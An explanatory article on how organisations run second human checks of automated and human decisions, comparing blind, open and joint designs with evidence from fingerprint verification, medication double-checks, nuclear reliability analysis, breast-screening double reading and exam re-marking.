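# Second human checks of automated output: blind, open and joint designs

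## What a second human check is and how it can be run

A second human check is a procedure in which two people examine the same result before an organisation acts on it. Many such results are now automated outputs, meaning that a machine produced them, such as a fingerprint match, a mark on a medical scan or a figure that software has extracted from a document. The first checker examines the output, and the second checker examines it afterwards or alongside the first. Fingerprint laboratories call the practice verification, hospitals call it double-checking and breast-screening programmes call it double reading. European Union law requires it for some biometric systems, in a provision that the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces.

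The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), a manual for nuclear and other hazardous sites, starts from the premise that even a proficient operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This argument depends on the two people working independently, which a second person's presence or signature does not guarantee. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check repeats the same comparison, so if the second person signs without comparing anything, only one check has happened.

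### One match, three ways to confirm it

Suppose a technician lifts a fingerprint from a window frame after a burglary. An examiner enters it into a search system, which compares it with a database of prints from known people and returns the most similar ones. Face searches work in much the same way. NPL (2025), the British national measurement laboratory, describes police searches that list the reference images that best match a submitted photograph. The US National Academies explain that face recognition software computes a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1, and that people take a high score as an indication of a match. A person still has to compare the images and decide whether they come from the same person.

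In the burglary case, one candidate stands out, and the first checker compares the two prints and concludes that the same finger left both. A single hit like this calls for caution, because a search of a large database looks for similar prints and can return a lookalike instead of the true source. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), a draft from a US body that develops forensic standards, advises laboratories to go beyond their ordinary second check when a search has led to a single identification. ("Friction ridge" refers to the ridged skin of fingers, palms and soles.) The laboratory must now decide how the second checker will work.

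In a **blind check**, the second checker decides without seeing the first checker's decision or notes. The *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012) from SWGFAST, an earlier US working group on fingerprints, has a coordinator keep the two checkers apart. The coordinator picks a second checker who has not worked on the case, withholds the first checker's name and passes on unmarked images of the two prints. The second checker may be told what surface the print came from and how the technician developed it. He or she analyses the window-frame print, compares it with the candidate's and records a conclusion, without consulting anyone who has already worked on the case. The coordinator then compares the two checkers' conclusions. If they agree, the match stands. If they differ, neither checker can overrule the other, and the case goes through the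 laboratory's procedure for conflicts, which is often arbitration by a third person or a panel.

Under OSAC's draft, the second checker may look at the first checker's work after recording their own conclusion. Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for revealing information in a fixed order, develops this idea much further.

In an **open check**, the second checker sees the first checker's decision before deciding. In the burglary case, the file arrives marked "identification", usually with the first checker's notes and an image on which the matching features are marked. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) defines an open check by the second checker's knowledge of the decision and treats access to the notes as optional. Its glossary entry for *open (non-blind) verification* adds that the second checker knows who the first one was, which matters when the first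 is a senior colleague.

The term "second human check" covers two different activities. Under OSAC's 2019 draft, the second checker should carry out and document a fresh examination before looking at the marked-up image. The draft also notes that some laboratories let the second checker work straight from the markings, and includes a caution to them about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Following a colleague's marks from point to point is a much weaker test than finding the points oneself. In both versions, the first decision stands unless the second checker objects.

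The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) describes an open check in current police use. An analyst at this state intelligence unit compares the candidates from a face search with the original photograph. If any look likely, the analyst should send the photograph and the results of the examination to a peer reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the analyst looks into the candidate's background and then passes the name on only as an investigative lead. When the analyst finds no likely candidate, the unit informs whoever asked for the search, and the policy provides for no review, so the second checker has no chance to recover a correct match that the analyst rejected.

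In a **joint check**, the two checkers examine the prints together and record one conclusion under both names. They sit at the same screen, and when one points to a place where a ridge ends, the other agrees or has doubts. The second checker sees everything when the first does and hears the first checker's opinion while it is still forming, so nobody can tell afterwards what either would have concluded alone.

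Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a scripted joint check for nurses, the read-read back procedure. One nurse reads the prescription aloud while the other checks the label, and then the second nurse reads the label back while the first checks it against the prescription. In some settings a joint check is the only kind that helps. The Department of Energy's guide gives the example of installing an electrical jumper where a mistake could shut down critical equipment, so a check afterwards would come too late. The operator and the verifier each identify the component and agree on what to do, and then the verifier watches while the operator does it. The guide calls this "concurrent dual verification".

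OSAC's "consensus opinion" resembles a joint check, except that several examiners first examine the prints separately and form their own opinions. They then discuss the prints and settle on a collective judgement.

### The colleague's decision and the machine's output

"Blind" can mean that the second checker doesn't see the first checker's decision or that the checkers don't see what the machine produced, and the two are easily confused. In the burglary case, the laboratory might hide the first checker's conclusion but still show the second checker that the software ranked this candidate first, with a score far above the rest. It could also remove ranks and scores from both checkers' screens, then give the second checker the first one's signed conclusion.

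The distinction matters in practice because both checkers see the machine's output. If a high score inclines the first checker towards a match, it can do the same to the second, and hiding the first checker's decision doesn't prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of one's own examination. An examiner shows it by comparing a top-ranked candidate more quickly and generously than they would have compared the same print further down the list.

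How much of the output an organisation can hide depends on the task. A radiologist can read a scan and record an opinion before the software's marks appear. A clerk can type the total from an invoice before seeing the total the software extracted. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' example of counting pills, the second person counts without knowing the first count, writes the number down and then compares the two. They point out that this works because counting generates new information. Someone comparing two existing pieces of information must read them first, and reading them creates an expectation. A good procedure can reduce that influence but never remove it.

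A second check of a database match can be only partly blind. The laboratory can withhold the score, the rank and the rest of the list, but the checker has to see the candidate, which is also the machine's output. A checker who knows that the pair of prints came from a search also knows that the software matched them.

The label on a checking procedure rarely makes clear what is hidden from the examiners. Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* reports that the Danish National ID Centre, which serves the country's immigration authorities, follows a "double blind" procedure for its half-day full face comparisons. "Double blind" could mean hiding the colleague's conclusion, the result of an earlier computer search, or both. Anyone copying the procedure would need to find out which.

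### Why order does not settle independence

Blind and open checks differ in the information that passes from one person to the other. A blind check often comes second in time, as an open check does. In SWGFAST's procedure, the first examiner may finish well before the coordinator chooses a second, and the check is still blind.

The Department of Energy treats independence as freedom from influence by the activity being checked. It recommends separating the operator and the verifier by time and distance. To explain why, it describes a verifier who stands beside an operator and watches them read the procedure, check the label, operate the component and tick off the step. The verifier naturally assumes that all went well, but the operator may have misread the label. A verifier who arrives later, goes through the procedure alone and reads each label is likely to notice. The delay helps only because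 the verifier did not watch the operator, and much of the benefit would be lost if the operator left a note saying "valve 3 closed, all fine".

A few words can spoil a check by telling the checker what to find. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says to a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

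Hiding the first decision does not make the two checkers' errors independent, either. Dependence is the degree to which the second checker is more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. It can come from influence between colleagues or from shared circumstances. ISMP separates slips that arise within one person, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed drug label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well be misled by the same label. In the burglary case, both examiners see the smear that looks like a ridge ending, whatever the coordinator hides.

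Just knowing that a colleague shares responsibility for a task can also lead people to put less effort into it, which is called social loafing. The first checker may look less carefully because someone else will look later, and the second because someone already has.

### What people mean by "independent"

Sources use "independent" so differently that the word is a poor guide to what the second checker saw. Some Dutch papers on breast screening call a second reading "independent" when the second radiologist knows the first one's opinion, and "blinded" when the second radiologist does not. In those papers, "independent" presumably means that a separate person reads the images. ISMP uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that two people check separately and neither knows the other's result.

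*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of nurses giving medicines in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The observers classed 36 of those checks (1.0%) as independent and 92.5% as "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. In the remaining cases the check was incomplete or missing. Compliance with the hospital's own rule was very high, but almost none of the checks were the independent kind that ISMP recommends.

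Many nurses see a double check as a joint task. Schwappach, Pfeiffer and Taxis (2016), in *Medication double-checking procedures in clinical practice*, surveyed 274 oncology nurses in three hospitals. Joint read-read back was the most common procedure, and 54% considered joint checking the essential characteristic of a double check, while 24% chose independent checking. Labelling the check "independent" on a form will not stop people who think it should be done together from sharing their findings.

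Staff can disagree about what the second person is confirming. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* studied 16 English hospital trusts. At one, the policy intended the second signature to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. A wrong pump setting could therefore carry two signatures when only one person had looked at it.

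Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, which reveals little about how independent or careful the check was. Pfeiffer and colleagues would replace the term "primed" with a description of how a procedure limits influence. For someone judging an existing check, it is useful to know what the second checker could see when recording a decision.

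### Missed errors, false alarms and rubber stamps

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A missed error occurs when the software proposes the wrong person and the checker confirms the match. A false alarm occurs when the software proposes the right person and the checker rejects or flags the match. Both terms describe the checker's response to the automated output, and they can differ from the terms used in a particular field. For example, if software marks a scan as clear although it shows a tumour, a radiologist who agrees has missed an error, even though nobody has flagged the scan as suspicious.

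The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker, or a pair of checkers, detects. It needs to be considered alongside false alarms, because a checker who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

A second check is a rubber stamp when it almost never catches what the first checker missed. Suppose a laboratory handles 1,000 wrong matches and the first checker rejects 900 of them. The second checker agrees with all 900 rejections and stops 2 of the 100 wrong matches that the first let through. The second check raises the catch rate only from 90% to 90.2%, even though the second checker made the right call on 902 of the 1,000 wrong matches. A better measure of the second check is the share of the first checker's misses that it catches, which here is 2 out of 100. A laboratory can't calculate that share from its ordinary records, because nobody knows which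 confirmed matches are wrong. A second checker who never objects may be inattentive, or the first checker may have left nothing to find.

A second check can become a rubber stamp without anyone intending it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes a rule that two registered nurses must sign for each medicine. The nurses were short of staff and time, so they met the rule with primed checks that the study calls "performative at best". Some also thought a full second check was unnecessary when they knew both the medicine and the patient. One nurse, asked about a dose that had not changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a sensible guess about the dose, but it ignores the possibility that someone has picked up the wrong vial.

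## How many more errors a second checker can catch

A second checker can add only what the first checker missed. Take 10,000 automated outputs, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong, and two checkers who each miss 20% of wrong outputs. The first catches 160 errors and lets 40 through. If one rejection is enough to stop an output, an error survives only when both people miss it:

chance that both miss = first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed

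If the second checker misses 20% of the 40 errors the first checker missed, 8 get through, and the pair's catch rate is 96%. If the second checker copies the first, all 40 get through, and the catch rate stays at 80% despite twice the work.

Multiplying 20% by 20% is correct only if the two people's misses are independent, meaning that an error the first checker missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other error. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work and both have the same error rate.

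### Putting a number on the overlap

A correlation, r, can express how far the two checkers' misses coincide. Give each checker a 1 for every error they miss and a 0 for every error they catch, then correlate the two sets of scores. An r of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and with equal miss rates an r of 1 means both people miss exactly the same errors. Writing m1 and m2 for the two miss rates:

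chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

The first term is the share of errors both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra share they miss because their misses are correlated. With both miss rates at 20%, the square root is 0.16, so the pair misses 4% of errors plus 16% times r. At r = 0.5, they miss 12%, or 24 of the 200 errors. The second checker catches 16 of the 40 errors that the first missed, whereas an independent checker would catch 32.

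When the miss rates differ, r can't reach 1, because the pair can't miss more errors than the better checker misses. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows how tight this limit can be. If one event has a probability of 70% and another 4%, the probability of the second given the first is at most 5.7%. In the running example, if the second checker missed only 5% of errors and the first missed all of those too, 10 errors would get through. That is close to the 8 that two independent checkers with 20% miss rates let through. The overlap would be as large as possible, but r would be only about 0.46, so a moderate r doesn't rule out complete overlap when one checker is much better than the other.

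### Why blind checkers miss the same errors

Hiding the first decision removes one cause of dependence, but another remains because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose that half of the 200 errors are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%. The first checker lets through 5 easy errors and 35 hard ones, so most of the errors left for the second checker are hard. Working blind, the second checker misses easy and hard errors at the same rates as the first, and on average 12.5 errors get through both checks. The pair misses 6.25% of all errors, compared with the 4% that independence would give, and r is about 0.14 even though the checkers shared no information.

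The more errors vary in how hard they are to catch, the fewer additional errors a second checker will find. In the extreme case, both checkers catch the same 80% of errors and cannot catch the other 20%, perhaps because the reference record they both consult is wrong. Even a strictly blind second check then catches no additional errors.

Software engineers face the same problem when they have separate teams write two versions of a program, hoping that the versions will not fail together. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that this brings some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much. According to *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability*, an exact calculation needs complete knowledge of how difficulty varies, which engineers are unlikely to have for software. Organisations rarely have this knowledge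 for their checkers either. If they know only that each person misses 20%, the pair could let through from 0 to 40 errors.

The low end of that range is possible because the two checkers may find different errors hard to catch. Suppose the second checker misses 35% of the errors that are easy for the first, and 5% of those that are hard for the first. Together they miss 1.75% of errors, or 3.5 on average, which is fewer than they would miss if their misses were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* makes the same point about programs where what is hard for one is easy for another, and treats a shared pattern of difficulty as the worst case. This is a reason to pair people with different training, or to give the second checker a different source to compare the output with.

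### Five levels of dependence

Safety analysts often have to estimate dependence without data. They can use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and a colleague developed at Sandia National Laboratories for nuclear weapons work. Swain and Guttmann's handbook (final edition 1983) applies it to power stations. THERP replaces the continuous range of dependence with five levels. In the formulas below, m is the second checker's miss rate when nothing else influences them.

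| Level of dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | With m = 20% | Errors both miss, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 20% | 8 |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 24% | 9.6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 31.4% | 12.6 |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 60% | 24 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40 |

The three middle formulas, for low, moderate and high dependence, move the miss rate a twentieth, a seventh and half of the way from m to 100%. When both checkers have the same miss rate, these fractions equal r, so high dependence corresponds to r = 0.5. The blind pair with easy and hard errors almost exactly matches moderate dependence.

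Swain and Guttmann choose a level of dependence by looking at how close two tasks are in time and place, and how similar the people are in status, training and responsibility. If unsure between two levels, they take the higher. They show how the method of checking matters with the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures again in the same direction, they assume high dependence. If he adds it from the bottom up, they assume low dependence rather than none, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice.

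They also describe a second check that had lost all its independence. At an assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, then watch the assembler and confirm the reading on the wrench. In practice, he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the part while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspector caught 90% of wrong settings would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

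Swain and Guttmann consider it a misconception that social loafing by the first checker could cancel out what the second one catches. They argue that the first person's errors would have to increase by more than the second person catches, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. The size of the increase needed depends on how much the second checker misses. If the second checker misses 60% of what gets past the first, the first checker's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to 33% before the pair did worse than one careful person. If the second misses 95%, a rise to just over 21% is enough.

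### How far the levels rest on data

The formulas for the three middle levels are based on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried placing the levels a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to complete dependence, but found the jump from zero to low dependence too large. For two tasks that each fail 1% of the time, that jump would have multiplied the joint failure rate by about 25. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave implausibly low joint failure rates. They called the values they settled on interim, doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem, and told analysts to use real data whenever they had it.

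They estimate that a checker misses 10% of errors in a routine check with a checklist or written procedure, 20% in a routine check without written materials, and 1% when the check involves a special measurement. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of industrial inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. For a second checker on a routine task they assume a 50% miss rate, and they count no benefit from a third.

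One experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite allows a rough test. Staff from an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in a first inspection and about another 15% in each of the next two. The second inspection caught about 15 of every 55 remaining defects, or 27%. If it would have caught 45% of the defects in uninspected material, r is about 0.4, between moderate and high dependence. This is only one result. The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas Swain and Guttmann expected less effort from second checkers in everyday work.

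The formulas also have a mathematical flaw. Herberger and Boring prove that the formulas agree with the laws of probability only when the two error rates are equal, as they are in the table. If the second checker misses 5% of errors, the formula for high dependence predicts that 21 errors get through, but a person who misses 5% of 200 errors lets through only 10. The prediction could still be right for an open check if seeing a colleague's approval makes the second checker miss more errors than they would alone. This can't happen in a blind check, so the formula is too pessimistic there.

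Later guidance puts more weight on why the first error happened. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, discuss a simpler method that borrowed THERP's levels and by default treats a second checker as at least moderately dependent. They limit this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they know and trust each other. If the first error was a slip by someone who understood the situation, they see no reason to expect a second error. But if it came from a wrong understanding, the next person may well share that understanding, and a different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee otherwise. New information that changes how people see the situation breaks the dependence. This favours giving a second checker fresh evidence over merely waiting a day.

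Analysts are still replacing the old THERP scale. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation EPRI released the final version of another method in 2025. Someone designing a check can use the THERP levels to see how sensitive a plan is to dependence, but needs a test with known errors to find out how dependent their own checkers are.

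### What the decision rule does to false alarms

All the figures so far assume that either checker can stop an output. This rule lets the fewest errors through, but it also rejects the largest number of correct outputs. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs, and these false alarms are independent, both checkers accept a correct output 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The false-alarm rate therefore rises from 5% to 9.75%.

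If both checkers must reject an output to stop it, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. But the catch rate also falls, from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so 72 errors get through, compared with 40 for a single checker.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs let through, of 200 | Correct outputs rejected, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 490 |
| Either may reject, independent | 8 | 956 |
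| Either may reject, r = 0.5 | 24 | 723 |
| Both must reject, independent | 72 | 25 |
| Both must reject, r = 0.5 | 56 | 257 |

Dependence between the checkers brings both rules closer to the result for one checker. The table uses the same r for misses and false alarms, though in practice the two values may differ. Under "either may reject", an independent second checker catches 32 more errors and adds about 466 false alarms, or about 15 per extra error caught. At r = 0.5 the ratio is the same, but the second checker catches only 16 more errors. Whether catching one more error justifies 15 false alarms depends on the consequences of a rejection. Repeating a fingerprint comparison is little trouble compared with accusing the wrong person, but in other work each rejection might delay something urgent.

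An organisation can adopt one of these rules without noticing when it decides which outputs go to the second checker. If only accepted outputs go on, as in the Indiana face-recognition policy, either checker can reject an output. If only rejected outputs go on and the second checker can reinstate them, an output is rejected only if both checkers reject it. The choice also changes the second checker's workload, which in the example would be either the 9,350 outputs the first checker accepts or the 650 the first checker rejects.

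Of the 9,350 accepted outputs, 40 are wrong, about one in 234. In the inspection studies that Swain and Guttmann reviewed, detection was poorer where 1% or fewer of the items were defective. A second checker who misses 20% of errors in a test with many errors may therefore miss more than 20% of these 40.

Sending disagreements to arbitration can avoid much of the trade-off. Two independent checkers would disagree about 64 wrong outputs and 931 correct ones. An arbitrator who decided all of these correctly would leave 8 missed errors and about 25 false alarms, but would have to examine 995 cases. The arbitrator would never see the 8 missed errors because both checkers would have accepted them.

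## Whether to show the second checker the first decision: evidence from mammography

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on what changes when a second checker can see the first decision. Two specialists, called readers, each look at a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Programmes screen very large numbers of women and later learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed, because these come to light before the next screening round, as what doctors call interval cancers. Few other organisations that run second checks have such a way to count the errors that both checkers missed.

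The readers examine the images rather than a machine's assessment of them, so these studies measure how one colleague influences another. A cancer corresponds to a wrong output, recalling a woman without cancer to a false alarm, and sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, to the catch rate. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall, and positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer.

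### Alternate months in the Netherlands

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, followed 87,487 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011. The programme alternated monthly between blind and open reading, so 44,491 examinations were read blind and 42,996 were read open. If the two readers disagreed, the programme always recalled the woman. The researchers then collected two years of hospital reports on recalled women and interval cancers.

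Sensitivity was 83% with blind reading and 76% with open reading. Blind reading also led to more recalls (3.3% of women against 2.8%) and more false alarms (2.6% against 2.2%). None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. Positive predictive value was nearly the same, at 22% for blind and 23% for open reading, so the extra recalls were about as likely as the others to reveal a cancer.

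The team calculated that, for every 1,000 women, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers at screening and leave 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but would also lead to 4.4 more recalls. That is about four false alarms for each extra cancer found, far fewer than the 15 for each extra error found in the earlier worked example.

The size of the gain in sensitivity is uncertain because even a study this large included only about 400 cancers per method, counting both those found at screening and those found later. A simple calculation from these numbers gives a range of about 2 to 13 percentage points for the true difference. Taken alone, the difference in cancers found at screening, 7.4 per 1,000 women against 6.5, could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

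### What English second readers copied

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. Fourteen centres used blind reading, 23 used open reading and 6 mixed the two. In blind mode, the software showed the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The second reader could have looked up that opinion in the paper notes, but would rarely have had time. When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group arbitrated.

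Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman made the second reader more likely to recall her too. Cooper and colleagues estimate that when the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blind to that decision and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time under either method.

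When one reader repeats another's mistake, radiologists call it alliterative error. Smith introduced the term in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology to cover both missed abnormalities and harmless findings that the first reader took too seriously. The English second readers seem to have repeated the first reader's false alarms but not the misses. This fits the study's totals. The second reader alone flagged 289 cancers with blind reading and 584 with open reading, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in both cases.

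The final results looked quite unlike the Dutch ones:

| | Dutch, blind | Dutch, open | English, blind | English, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

In England, blind reading went with fewer recalls and a higher positive predictive value, while sensitivity stayed the same. (The English figures count interval cancers over three years and the Dutch over two, so the sensitivities of the two countries are not directly comparable.)

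### What happens after a disagreement

Much of the contrast comes from how each programme handled disagreement between its readers. The Dutch programme let either reader recall a woman. Under that rule, if the first reader recalls her, the second reader's decision doesn't change the outcome. Seeing the first decision matters only when the first reader found nothing and this persuades the second not to recall a woman they would otherwise have recalled. Blinding the second reader therefore leads to more recalls by one reader alone, and the programme acts on all of them, whether correct or mistaken.

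When disagreements go to arbitration, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall can prevent a false alarm from being caught. Suppose English first readers recall 1,000 women. At the raw disagreement rates, a blind second reader would disagree with 386 of those recalls and an open one with 330. The 56 women who make up the difference would get a third look under blind reading. Under open reading they would usually go straight to further tests because two readers appear to agree, so arbitration could not remove the false alarms among them.

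If this explanation is right, blind reading would have produced better recalls rather than more of them had the Dutch programme used arbitration. The Dutch team tested this on 84,927 of the examinations by asking a third radiologist to decide, after the fact, the cases on which the original readers had disagreed. Such cases were far more common under blind reading, and they accounted for 57% of the recalls in blind months, compared with 29% in open months.

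In one version, the team sent every disagreement to the third radiologist, and Cooper and colleagues summarise the results. In the other, described by Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, the team sent only disagreements over findings with a low suspicion of cancer. These findings made up about a third of recalls, and about 7% of them proved to be cancer.

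| Rule for disagreements | Recalled, blind / open | Cancers found per 1,000, blind / open | Sensitivity, blind / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman | 3.4% / 2.8% | 7.5 / 6.6 | 83.2% / 76.0% |
| Arbitrate low-suspicion findings | 2.8% / 2.5% | 7.3 / 6.5 | 81.2% / 74.6% |
| Arbitrate every disagreement | 2.2% / 2.3% | 6.8 / 6.3 | 76.0% / 72.7% |

As predicted, blind reading no longer led to more recalls once there was full arbitration. Its advantage in sensitivity fell from about 7 points to about 3, and its positive predictive value was higher, at 31.2% against 27.5%. This is close to the English pattern, although the difference in predictive value is based on about 950 recalls for each method and could be due to chance. The third radiologist was also working in a research exercise, where the answers did not affect any woman's care.

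The open programme without arbitration recalled 2.8% of women and found 76.0% of cancers. The blind programme with full arbitration found the same share of cancers with about a fifth fewer recalls, while the blind programme with partial arbitration recalled the same share of women as the open programme and found 81.2% of cancers. An organisation that keeps its checkers independent can therefore choose, through its rule for disagreements, whether to catch more errors or raise fewer false alarms. Independent checking requires more arbitration work, since blind readers disagree more often.

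Cooper and colleagues note that, under the Dutch rule, blind reading also increased the number of women who had a needle biopsy and turned out not to have cancer. Ultrasound-guided biopsies of this kind rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women screened, and X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9.

The rule for disagreements does not explain everything. Under the Dutch rule, blind reading can raise sensitivity only if second readers flag more of the women the first reader passed, or if first readers recall more women. English second readers flagged women the first reader had passed equally often under both methods, so hiding the first decision might have found few extra cancers in England even without arbitration. Perhaps English readers needed less confidence to contradict a colleague because the result was a third opinion, whereas a Dutch reader who overrode a visible "no recall" sent a woman to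 hospital on their judgement alone. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Months against centres

The English study included almost 13 times as many women as the Dutch one, but the Dutch study is better evidence of cause and effect. In the Netherlands the method depended on the month, so the women and the radiologists should have been similar in blind and open months. However, the study was not a randomised trial, it covered only one region, and readers almost certainly knew which method was in use. A first reader who knows that a colleague will see the decision may decide differently. An organisation that changes its method would get that effect too, but the study can't separate it from the effect on second readers.

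English centres chose their own method, and those that chose blind reading may have differed in other ways, such as having more experienced staff. First readers recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blind and 5.35% where the second reader was not, which suggests that the centres did differ. First readers made these decisions before any second opinion existed, so copying cannot account for the difference.

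That gap is large enough to matter. First readers recalled about 5% fewer women, in relative terms, under blind reading than under open reading, as did the whole programme after arbitration. First readers' recalls were also more accurate under blind reading. Based on the published totals, the programme later confirmed cancer in 15.8% of the women they recalled, against 14.5% under open reading. The advantage in positive predictive value was therefore present before the second reading.

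Cooper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference: first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, regular independent reading may train people to read better, or the centres may simply differ. They adjusted for differences between centres and readers, and repeated the analysis in the six centres that used both methods, where the odds of recall after arbitration were still about 12% lower with blind reading. This comparison removes some of the differences between centres but not the effect of individual readers' choices, because the first reader selected the method and the second could change it.

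The evidence that second readers copied first readers' recalls is stronger than the evidence that blind reading improved the final results. If blind centres were just more cautious about recalling women, their second readers should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader passed, but they did not. First readers in the open arrangement recalled more women and were right less often, so independent second readers should have agreed with them less, but the second readers who could see the first decision agreed more.

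Cooper and colleagues recommend blind reading for centres that arbitrate disagreements, and the Dutch team recommends it for its own programme. *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*, a paper on breast cancer surgery, reports that a southern Dutch screening region has since replaced open reading with blind reading. European guidelines also used to recommend blind reading, but the version Cooper and colleagues consulted makes no recommendation about it outside research.

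### A second reader who can choose to look

Some systems hide the first opinion until the second reader asks to see it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations from a Scottish centre that worked this way. They measured how often each pair of readers agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance, and compared this with the readers' years of experience.

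The more experience second readers had relative to the first reader, the less they agreed with that reader (correlation −0.40). Four of the 11 readers also showed a different level of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second. Independent readers would have little reason to behave like this. De Vries and colleagues conclude that junior readers were relying on senior ones, though the records did not show who had looked at the first opinion.

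Pairs who agreed more did not find measurably more or fewer cancers. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only 712 cancers across 81 pairs, about nine each, and did not count interval cancers. The effect on workload was clearer, with pairs whose agreement score was 0.8 sending 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than pairs who scored 0.4. A manager might therefore mistake the junior reader's deference for efficiency.

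De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could begin as open second readers to learn from experienced colleagues. That may be good training, but a programme that counts such a reading as its second check relies largely on one person. An organisation that lets checkers reveal the first decision could at least require them to record their own decision before looking, and log when they look.

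### Exam scripts with the first mark removed

Exam boards also have to choose whether to show a second examiner the first examiner's marks, and they can experiment without putting patients at risk. In Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, reports in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) that the new marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.7 when the examiners could see the original marks and 5.5 when they could not.

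Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, found the same effect in two exam subjects. For each subject, experienced examiners re-marked 200 scripts with the original marks visible and the same 200 with the marks removed. No examiner saw the same script twice.

| | Classical Greek, marks visible | Classical Greek, marks removed | English, marks visible | English, marks removed |
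|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total as the first examiner | 50% | 17% | 36% | 3% |
| Average difference, in marks | 0.67 | 1.97 | 1.84 | 5.64 |
| Scripts differing by more than 10% of the mark range | 0 | 5 | 23 | 103 |

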